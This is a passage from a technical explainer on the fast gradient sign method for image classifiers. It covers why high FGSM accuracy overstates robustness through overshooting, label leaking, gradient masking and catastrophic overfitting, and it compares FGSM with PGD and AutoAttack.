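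Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the attack, its settings, the software version and how they prepared the data. The FGSM formula in their own report mistakenly leaves out the sign function and adds ε times the raw gradient. In the three-feature example at ε = 0.1, that formula would lower the score only to 0.41, instead of 0.25 with the sign function. The difference grows for confident predictions, whose gradients are close to zero, so a program that followed the printed formula would make many models look more robust than they are.

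### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates, which are one minus FGSM accuracy. They tested a softmax classifier (a linear model with one score per label) and several maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several weighted sums. They also recorded the average probability each model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
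|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network, adversarially trained | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |

They justified the large MNIST budget by noting that each pixel essentially means "ink" or "no ink", and that people could still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images, so it isn't comparable with today's 8/255. The values in those images have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so each value moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

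Combining models gave little protection against FGSM. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of MNIST images perturbed to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those perturbed to fool only one member.

Adversarial training in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" minimises the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version, which is recomputed as the network changes. To first order, the FGSM loss is the original loss plus ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the original loss with respect to the image. The average is therefore the original loss plus (ε/2)‖g‖₁, so the training penalises large gradients, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show.

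This training reduced the error both under FGSM and on unaltered digits. The error on unaltered digits averaged 0.78% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training.

A 2014 result suggests that FGSM no longer found the worst perturbations once a network had been adversarially trained. The trained network misclassified 17.9% of the examples built on itself, but 19.6% of those built on the original network. Its worst-case accuracy was therefore at most 80.4%, below its FGSM accuracy of 82.1%.

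### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because neural networks are too linear. Developers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, and in a linear function many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Before 2014, researchers had guessed that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, with rare pockets of wrong answers close to every image.

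The 2014 experiments gave some support to several predictions of the hypothesis. One gradient should be enough to fool a network, as it was with FGSM. Adversarial examples should fill wide regions in the right direction instead of isolated pockets. When one digit was moved along the FGSM direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly and its wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Models that learn similar weights should make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is less linear, the agreement with the maxout network was 54.3%.

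The RBF network responds only to inputs close to patterns it has learned. FGSM caused it to misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was just 1.2%. It was also a much weaker classifier, so its low confidence doesn't show that an accurate nonlinear network would resist attacks.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that linearity isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples. They constructed two classes of images with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and use the right half, so changing its answer requires turning the black half at least grey, which anyone would notice.

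Tanay and Griffin also dispute the argument that high dimension makes classifiers vulnerable, because adding pixels can increase the original score as fast as the attacker's effect on it. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of pixels, but that this growth disappears with strong regularisation (penalties that discourage steep gradients). This may explain the disagreement, since Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers were also strongly regularised.

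Tanay and Griffin's alternative to the linearity explanation is that adversarial examples arise where a decision boundary lies close to the data and tilts in directions in which the data hardly vary. This tilt barely affects test accuracy, but it lets a small perturbation move an input across the boundary. Under this account, a linear classifier may or may not have adversarial examples.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the hypothesis directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and they computed exactly where the line from an image to its FGSM-perturbed version passes from one piece to the next. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction did.

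Crossing many pieces matters because their slopes differ. The gradients along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. Adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input, so they were more linear near the data than ordinary networks. The hypothesis instead links resistance to nonlinearity.

These measurements are strong evidence against the literal reading of the hypothesis that the gradient hardly changes between an image and its FGSM version. They don't rule out a weaker reading, because FGSM only needs enough correct signs to raise the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term closely predicted the damage from small perturbations.

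Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved a version of the hypothesis for two-layer networks with random weights in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. They consider inputs of length √n, where n is the number of features. With high probability, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both about 1. The gradient hardly changes over a distance of about 1, so a step of that length along it is enough to reverse the output's sign. For 3,072 features, the step is about 1/55 of the input's length, up to a constant factor.

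*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to random networks with more layers. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) extends it to networks in the lazy regime, where training barely moves the weights from their random starting values. In practice, training usually moves the weights much further, so the proofs explain why one step can succeed but not why trained networks remain vulnerable.

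*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) both found no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis propose superposition as an explanation, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An attacker can then activate many unrelated features slightly, and their overlaps with the target feature add up. The linearity hypothesis involves the same arithmetic, but with pixels instead of features inside the network.

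In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes networks drop features that small perturbations can reverse, which leaves fewer features to store.

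## Why high FGSM accuracy does not show robustness

When FGSM makes a model misclassify an image, the altered image is a real adversarial example, so low FGSM accuracy proves that the model is fragile. High FGSM accuracy is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a single gradient step reliably finds the worst point in the perturbation ball only if the loss is close to linear there. The largest gaps between FGSM accuracy and worst-case accuracy occur in networks trained on one-step adversarial examples, which tend to have the highest FGSM accuracy.

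### Overshooting

FGSM always moves the full distance ε, so it can step over an error that lies closer to the input. Suppose an input has one feature, which the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1. Let the model's margin, the true label's score minus the highest other score, be

margin(δ) = 4(δ + 0.5)² − 0.2

The model is correct whenever the margin is positive. At δ = 0 the margin is 0.8 and its slope is 4, so lowering δ initially reduces the margin, and FGSM steps to δ = −1. A linear margin would be −3.2 there, but the actual margin reaches its lowest point at δ = −0.5 and rises back to 0.8 at δ = −1. The model is still correct at the point FGSM tests, although every δ between about −0.72 and −0.28 causes an error.

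PGD with a step size of 0.25, starting from the unaltered input, first moves to δ = −0.25, where the margin is 0.05. Its second step reaches δ = −0.5, where the margin is −0.2 and the model misclassifies the input.

The result of FGSM on this input changes twice as ε grows:

| ε | Margin at the FGSM point | Lowest margin in the ball | FGSM result | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | correct | correct |
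| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | error | error |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.2 | correct | error |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | correct | error |

If enough inputs behave like this, FGSM accuracy rises with ε, which worst-case accuracy never does.

Kurakin and colleagues observed such a rise on ImageNet with their least-likely-label attack, a one-step method closely related to FGSM. An undefended network correctly classified 27.2% of the attacked images at ε = 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255. The test set has 50,000 images, so the attack caused an error at 8/255 but not at 16/255 on at least 1,150 of them. The accuracy of a deeper undefended network also rose, from 30.0% to 31.6%.

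FGSM can overshoot on some images even when accuracy falls as the step grows. In another of their experiments, an undefended network's accuracy under FGSM itself fell from 40.7% at 2/255 to 36.7% at 16/255. The larger step may still have overshot on some images, as long as it fooled the network on more new ones.

### Robustness to one step only

Kurakin and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with examples from the least-likely-label attack. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16/255 for every example, because networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. They then tested the network with the same one-step attack and with an iterative version, which takes steps of 1/255 (ten of them at ε = 8/255).

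| Network | Attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | one step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Trained on one-step examples | one step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Undefended | iterative | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained on one-step examples | iterative | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At 8/255, training raised accuracy under the one-step attack by 47 percentage points, but accuracy under the iterative attack by only about one point. The trained network's worst-case accuracy is therefore at most about 3%, although it scored 74.5% on one-step examples. Against a different iterative attack, which repeats FGSM in small steps, the trained network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one (23.5% versus 26.4%).

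Kurakin and colleagues reported this weakness but argued that the network would still resist attackers who can't see its weights. Such attackers have to build their examples on another model, and iterative examples transferred poorly. Only 9% to 15% of the iterative least-likely-label examples that fooled one ImageNet network also fooled another, compared with 47% to 59% of FGSM examples. An attacker without the weights would therefore do best with one-step attacks, which the network seemed to resist.

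A year later, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that this argument fails. They tested the same trained network with one-step examples at a budget of 16/256. It misclassified 26.6% of the examples built from its own gradients, but 36.3% of those built from the gradients of an undefended network with a different architecture. An attacker who couldn't see the weights therefore caused more errors than one who could, which suggests that the network's own gradients were misleading.

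### Label leaking

Training on FGSM examples can even make a network more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. They compared two ImageNet networks, each tested with the same one-step attack that they had used to train it:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
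| One step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, FGSM reduced the first network's error rate from 23.4% to 11.3%. Kurakin and colleagues point out that accuracy on attacked images should never exceed clean accuracy if the attack works, because that would mean the perturbations had made the images easier to classify.

Their explanation is that FGSM needs the true label to compute the loss, so the perturbation contains information about that label. For example, suppose a dataset has two labels, A and B, and one pixel is 0.5 in every image, so it carries no information about the label. If darkening the pixel raises the loss for A and brightening it raises the loss for B, FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes the pixel to 0.4 in every image of class A and to 0.6 in every image of class B. A network trained on these perturbed images can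 learn that 0.4 means A and 0.6 means B, and ignore the rest of the image.

This shortcut requires a curved loss. FGSM darkens the pixel because darkening it slightly raises the loss for A, but darkening it by the full 0.1 has to lower that loss for the shortcut to work. In a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, because it never lowers the loss for the true label.

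Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the model correctly classifies the image that the attack produced with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding image produced without that label. They found that the network from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 experiments leaked 79 labels on the 10,000 MNIST test digits at ε = 0.3. FGSM caused many more errors than that, so the overall accuracy had not revealed the problem.

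The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

The usual procedure for computing FGSM accuracy hides label leaking, because it counts every image the model misclassified before the attack as an error. The first network in the table would score at most 76.6%, and its score would not show that the attack had corrected thousands of its mistakes.

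Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, dispute this explanation. They trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network on examples from the least-likely-label attack, so no perturbation in training used a true label. The network still scored higher on FGSM images at 16/255 (95.2%) than on unaltered images (92.3%). Its accuracy under an iterative attack was only 9.2%, even though that attack was limited to 4/255.

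They argue that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training, because the training reverses the gradient along the attack's path. In a smaller network trained the same way, they found that the correlation between the gradients at the original image and at its FGSM version became slightly negative at budgets between about 1/255 and 3/255. Where the two gradients point in opposite directions, continuing in the original direction lowers the loss again, so a larger step can correct the network's answer.

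This is good evidence that a network doesn't need to see true labels in its training perturbations. But the true label may still matter, because Na and colleagues used it to build the FGSM test images. Against the least-likely-label attack at 16/255, the same network scored 90.7%, below its clean accuracy. In both studies, accuracy rose above the clean level only when the test perturbation depended on the true label. The two explanations are compatible. The perturbation supplies information about the correct answer, and a loss that bends back lets the network use that information.

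### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients stop pointing to adversarial examples that still exist. In the very confident network that Croce and Hein tested, the gradients were too small to be useful. Tramèr and colleagues describe another form, in which the gradients are large but point in unhelpful directions. They also explain why training on one-step examples can cause this form.

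Adversarial training with FGSM minimises the loss at the point that the one-step attack reaches. A sufficiently flexible network can achieve this by reducing the loss throughout the ball, as its developers want. But it can also distort the loss surface around each image so that the single step reaches a point with low loss, while the loss stays high elsewhere in the ball.

The one-feature model in the overshooting example has a loss of the second kind. Its margin at δ = −1 is the same as on the original input, so training on that point would not correct the error at δ = −0.5. Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum, because it can satisfy the training objective just as well as real robustness does.

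They looked for signs of it in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained, and used an iterative attack to estimate the highest loss in each ball. They also measured the cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 if two perturbations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Measurement | Undefended network | Trained on one-step examples |
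|---|---|---|
| One-step loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of the two perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The larger gradient rules out the benign explanation that the loss had become flat around the images. On the undefended network, a single step still reached only about a fifth of the loss that the iterative attack found. A one-step attack can therefore be far from the worst case even without gradient masking, although this one fooled the network on most images.

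The training also weakened the examples themselves. An undefended network of another architecture misclassified 31.1% of the one-step examples built on the trained network, compared with 39.2% of those built on an ordinary network. If the trained network had only learned to resist strong perturbations, its examples should have fooled other models about as often as the ordinary network's did.

Tramèr and colleagues partly avoided the masking by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. The step moves the attack away from the sharply curved region next to the image. With the same total perturbation budget, the randomised attack caused more errors than FGSM on both adversarially trained and undefended models.

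### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can appear suddenly during training. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy under the attack used for training and a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger attack. Unlike ordinary overfitting, which is a gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on test images, this collapse affects both sets because the network has overfitted to the training attack.

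Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training images), while it still resisted FGSM. In three runs with different random seeds, this collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. These are the last saved version before the collapse and the next one:

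| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine similarity of the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In versions saved every 25 batches, most of the fall happened within 75 batches, or about a fifth of an epoch. The cosine similarity dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, which was some warning of the fall. About 16% of the images that the network had initially classified robustly became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to have the smallest margins.

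A developer who watches only clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy would think the training was going well. Some iterative attacks can be just as misleading. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 had risen to 86% when ten-step PGD fooled the network on nearly every image. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting value, which is less than the perturbation budget. In a related experiment with a different training method, one network still scored 59% on the validation images under ten-step PGD at the end of training, but on the test set it scored 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack.

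Several groups have found that the collapse produces the overshooting described above. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli plotted the decision boundaries of collapsed networks and found a new boundary along the FGSM direction, so small FGSM steps fooled the network more often than full-size ones. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that the loss peaked in the middle of the perturbation budget. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes networks that withstand the largest perturbation but not a smaller one.

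*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) measured FGSM accuracy at many budgets for a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. Testing such a network only at its training budget is therefore particularly misleading, and testing at several smaller budgets would expose the problem.

A one-step attack can also fail without overshooting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed a collapse in networks trained on single steps of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves the input only that far. The steps became too short to cause errors, and no new boundary formed along the attack's path.

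Once FGSM stops producing harmful images, the network is effectively training on clean data, which helps explain why clean accuracy rises and robustness rarely returns. Pan also reports that the training loss is nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one. Pan interpolated linearly between a running average of the network's weights, which was still robust, and the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77%.

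Pan concludes that the weights drift away from the robust region because nothing in the training loss pulls them back. This explains the lack of recovery better than it explains the start of the collapse. If the drift were purely random, resetting the weights to their running average should undo it. Such resets didn't solve the problem with plain FGSM training, and when Pan allowed unlimited resets, the reset rule triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, so something in FGSM training appears to push the weights steadily in a harmful direction.

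Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model return a certain label whenever a trigger pattern appears. They propose that FGSM perturbations contain a weak pattern for each class and that the network comes to rely on these patterns, in a way that resembles label leaking.

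To test this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks at 16/255 with a version of FGSM that starts from a random point. The network trained with this method alone collapsed, ending with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD. When they added a penalty on perturbations that resembled the average for their class, the network didn't collapse, and it ended with 44.2% under FGSM and 34.0% under PGD. But the penalty may have worked only by making the perturbations more varied, which can prevent collapse for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations for different classes largely overlapped after a collapse, so any class-specific pattern must be a small part of them.

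### How often training collapses

The collapse is common when developers train a network from scratch with plain FGSM at the usual budgets. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli cite an earlier study in which it happened at every budget above 6/255. Starting from a random point in the ball delays it, but de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that networks trained this way still collapsed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 6/255 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Their method, N-FGSM, prevented the collapse in their experiments by adding stronger noise to each image and not clipping the result back to the ball.

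Many newer one-step methods look stable on standard datasets. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained networks with 19 fast methods and two multi-step versions of PGD training, with three random seeds each. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the fast methods had a standard deviation in AutoAttack accuracy below one percentage point across seeds. The best fast methods reached about 50% accuracy, close to the 50.5% of the stronger PGD version, in less than half the training time.

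These results understate how often training collapses, because Pan and Yao tested the version of each network that had scored best under PGD during training, and they averaged its weights over time. Plain FGSM training therefore scored 37.3% instead of nearly zero. Pan later examined the benchmark's training curves and found that at least 11 of the 57 CIFAR-10 runs with fast methods had collapsed. Pan counted a run as collapsed only if PGD accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stayed below 10% for three more, while FGSM accuracy remained above 30%.

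The collapse is visible even in the final scores of one method, ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss. Its mean AutoAttack accuracy was 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give those figures.

Success on CIFAR-10 doesn't guarantee stability elsewhere. Teymourian and colleagues tested one-step methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and on a 100-class version of ImageNet. AAER is a method that penalises adversarial examples whose loss is lower than that of the original image, and SORA is their own method, which adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. The AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255 were:

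| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 1.89% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 35.54% | 18.56% |

Teymourian and colleagues used each method's best published settings without adapting them to the new data, which may put the older methods at a disadvantage. However, they also searched for better settings and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss of performance on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

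Plain FGSM is much safer for fine-tuning a network that is already robust than for training one from scratch. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) used it to adapt a robust image model to new datasets and saw no collapse at 4/255 or 8/255, whereas a network they trained from scratch at 8/255 ended with almost no accuracy under PGD. On average, the FGSM-tuned networks were only 0.39 and 1.39 percentage points less robust, respectively, than those fine-tuned with PGD, and training took a quarter of the time. Signs of overfitting began at 12/255 when they retrained all the weights, but training remained stable even at 32/255 when they retrained only the final layer. They suggest that keeping most of the weights fixed prevents the network from reaching the degenerate minimum.

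## In what sense FGSM accuracy is the most basic measure

Calling FGSM accuracy the most basic measure of adversarial robustness could mean that it is the simplest measure, the earliest, the weakest, or the one that takes the least computation. It could also mean that FGSM accuracy defines robustness, which is a much stronger claim.

### Cost

FGSM needs one gradient per input. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested CIFAR-10 networks using PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, which needs up to 500 gradients per input. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack needs even more. Its three gradient-based attacks make 19 runs of 100 steps each, for a total of 1,900 steps, and its fourth attack, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries.

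Scionis and colleagues measure an attack's computation by counting forward passes (predictions) and backward passes (gradients). They report that AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 passes. FGSM uses three passes: one forward and one backward to get the gradient, and another forward to classify the perturbed input.

| Test | Passes per input | Passes for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy of each input | 1 | 10,000 |
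| FGSM | 3 | 30,000 |
| PGD, 50 steps and 10 restarts | about 1,000 | about 10 million |
| AutoAttack | up to 7,566 | up to 76 million |

Among robustness measures that use gradients, FGSM accuracy requires the least computation, along with accuracy under other one-step attacks such as a step towards the least likely label. Average accuracy under random noise requires even less because it needs no gradient.

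FGSM's speed matters more to evaluators than to attackers. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Speed matters most in adversarial training, which attacks the training images again in every epoch. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training with one FGSM step from a random start took 12 minutes, while training with seven PGD steps took 69.

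A test that uses more computation isn't always stronger. Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to choose combinations of attacks, then tested those combinations on 13 other models. For ℓ2 perturbations, a combination limited to 4,000 passes estimated the robustness curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13.

### Simplicity

PGD becomes FGSM if it starts at the unaltered input and takes one step of size ε. The projection onto the ball then has no effect, because the step can't leave the ball. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes FGSM as one iteration of the projected gradient method.

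FGSM also has fewer settings to get wrong. Both attacks need an ε and a loss, but PGD also needs a number of steps, a step size and a number of restarts. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran PGD on MNIST with 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 0.2, so at ε = 0.3 a pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range can't reach the other end. FGSM uses the full ε in its single step, apart from any clipping.

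The starting point used in FGSM can greatly affect the robustness of a network trained on its examples. Wong and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples that started from the unaltered image, and another on examples that started from a random point in the ball. Under PGD with 500 gradients, the first network's accuracy was 0.00% and the second's was 44.01%. Some papers call both versions FGSM, so a paper that reports FGSM accuracy should state the starting point.

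FGSM accuracy is simple to compute, but worst-case accuracy is simpler to define. Defining worst-case accuracy requires only the model's answers, the true labels and a norm ball, while defining FGSM accuracy also requires a loss function, its gradient and a rule for moving the input.

### Priority

FGSM dates from 2014, a year after Szegedy and colleagues reported the average distortion needed to fool a network. Kurakin and colleagues note that the 2013 search minimised the size of the perturbation, while FGSM fixes a limit on that size in advance.

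Szegedy and colleagues measured accuracy under attack before FGSM existed, by testing how often digits distorted to fool one network also fooled another. Goodfellow and colleagues contributed an attack fast enough to run on a whole test set, or at every step of training.

### Strength as evidence

A model that is correct everywhere in an input's norm ball is also correct at the point FGSM reaches. High FGSM accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for high worst-case accuracy. The measure is probably best understood as basic in the sense that it sets a minimum requirement.

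How much a score reveals depends on how high it is. Hummel and colleagues trained a small MNIST network without any defence and attacked it with both methods:

| ε | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
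| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

At ε = 0.30, FGSM alone shows that the network isn't robust. The network's worst-case accuracy is at most 1.72%, so a stronger attack could lower the estimate by less than two points. At ε = 0.15, FGSM fools the network on fewer than half of the digits but PGD fools it on two-thirds, so the FGSM score alone could be misleading. The two attacks give nearly the same accuracy at the smallest budgets, where the loss is close to linear.

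This network was trained without any defence. The gap can be much larger in networks trained on one-step examples, because of gradient masking, label leaking and catastrophic overfitting.

### Two models with identical decisions

The main objection to treating FGSM accuracy as a definition of robustness is that it can differ between two models that give the same answer to every possible input. This is because it depends on the models' gradients as well as their answers. Worst-case accuracy depends only on the answers, so it would be the same for both models.

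The earlier three-pixel classifier returns A whenever z = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.6 is positive. If its test set has five images with true label A, and their values of z are −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the classifier gets four of them right. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can lower each z by 0.4 (assuming no pixel is too close to 0 or 1), so the classifier gets only the last two right.

A second classifier computes 1,000z and also returns A when the result is positive. Multiplying by 1,000 doesn't change the sign, so the two classifiers always agree. But the size of the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the true label. On the image with z = 0.2, 1 − p is 0.45 for the first classifier and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for the second. The 32-bit numbers commonly used for neural networks can't represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the second classifier's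 gradient as zero. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image doesn't change.

| Measure | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 40% | 40% |
| FGSM accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 40% | 80% |

The first classifier's FGSM accuracy is exactly right, and the second's equals its clean accuracy.

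Croce and Hein showed the same effect on the very confident CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy had barely fallen under Auto-PGD. With the network's original scores, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. They then divided the scores by 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes none of the network's decisions, and this alone made PGD much more effective.

Computer rounding explains this difference when there are two labels. With exact numbers, the second classifier's gradient would be tiny but would have the right signs, and FGSM accuracy would be 40% for both classifiers. With three or more labels, rescaling the scores can change FGSM's result even without rounding. In the earlier model with one input, x = 0.5, the true label A always scores 0, while B scores 4x − 3 and C scores 0.4 − x. FGSM with ε = 0.15 raised x and missed the error at x = 0.35. The slope of the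 loss has the same sign as 4 times B's probability minus C's probability. With the original scores, B has 16% and C has 40%, so the slope is positive. Multiplying all three scores by 10 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but B's probability falls below 0.01% and C's falls to 27%. The slope is now negative, so FGSM lowers x and finds the error.

Some classifiers have no usable gradient. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that assigns each input to the best-matching of many stored categories. Standard gradient attacks are poorly suited to this winner-take-all choice, so the researchers built a smooth approximation of the model and used its gradients. Worst-case accuracy is well defined for such a classifier, but its FGSM accuracy depends on which approximation the evaluator chooses.

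The objection applies to other gradient attacks too. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network with 93.52% clean accuracy kept 89.48% under Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 0.00% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. Uesato and colleagues call the error rate under a given attack surrogate risk. Accuracy under any one attack only estimates worst-case accuracy, and FGSM gives an especially rough estimate.

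### Defining robustness by a named test

One could reply by defining robustness operationally, as whatever a specified test measures. If that test is FGSM, accuracy on the perturbed test set defines robustness, so it can't be a bad estimate of it. This position is consistent, and many scientific measurements were first defined by a fixed procedure.

The drawback is that the definition has to include every detail of the procedure, such as the loss, the clipping and even the precision of the arithmetic. Under this definition, the two classifiers above differ in robustness although nobody could tell them apart by their answers. We also learn little from such a score about how a classifier would fare against attackers, who don't have to follow the procedure. Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model must not restrict how an attacker searches for a perturbation. Mądry and colleagues chose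 worst-case loss as their goal for a similar reason, since they wanted a guarantee against every allowed perturbation instead of a defence against specific known attacks.

The operational reading is harmless if the result is reported with the name of the test. For example, "70% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255" is true and checkable. But if the same result is called "70% robust accuracy", readers may assume that no perturbation within the budget would fool the model on that 70% of inputs.

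### Present-day use

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) come close to an operational definition in *Beyond Accuracy*, which compares 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including calibration, fairness and adversarial robustness. Their table of definitions describes adversarial robustness as the share of images classified correctly after an FGSM or PGD attack, relative to clean accuracy. But they call all their tests "merely proxies" for the qualities they care about, so they don't hold the strict operational view.

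They combine FGSM and PGD accuracy into one number by taking the geometric mean (the square root of their product) and dividing it by clean accuracy. Suppose two models both have 80% clean accuracy. The first scores 50% under FGSM and 2% under PGD, and the second scores 20% and 5%. Both get a robustness of 12.5%, although the second is correct two and a half times as often under PGD, the stronger attack. Counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks would avoid this, and would give at most 2% for the first model and 5% for the second.

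Hesse and colleagues checked their measure against AutoAttack and reached very similar conclusions. This supports using the measure to compare hundreds of models with a manageable amount of computation, especially if few of them have defences that might distort gradients. It supports FGSM itself less strongly, because PGD may account for most of the agreement.

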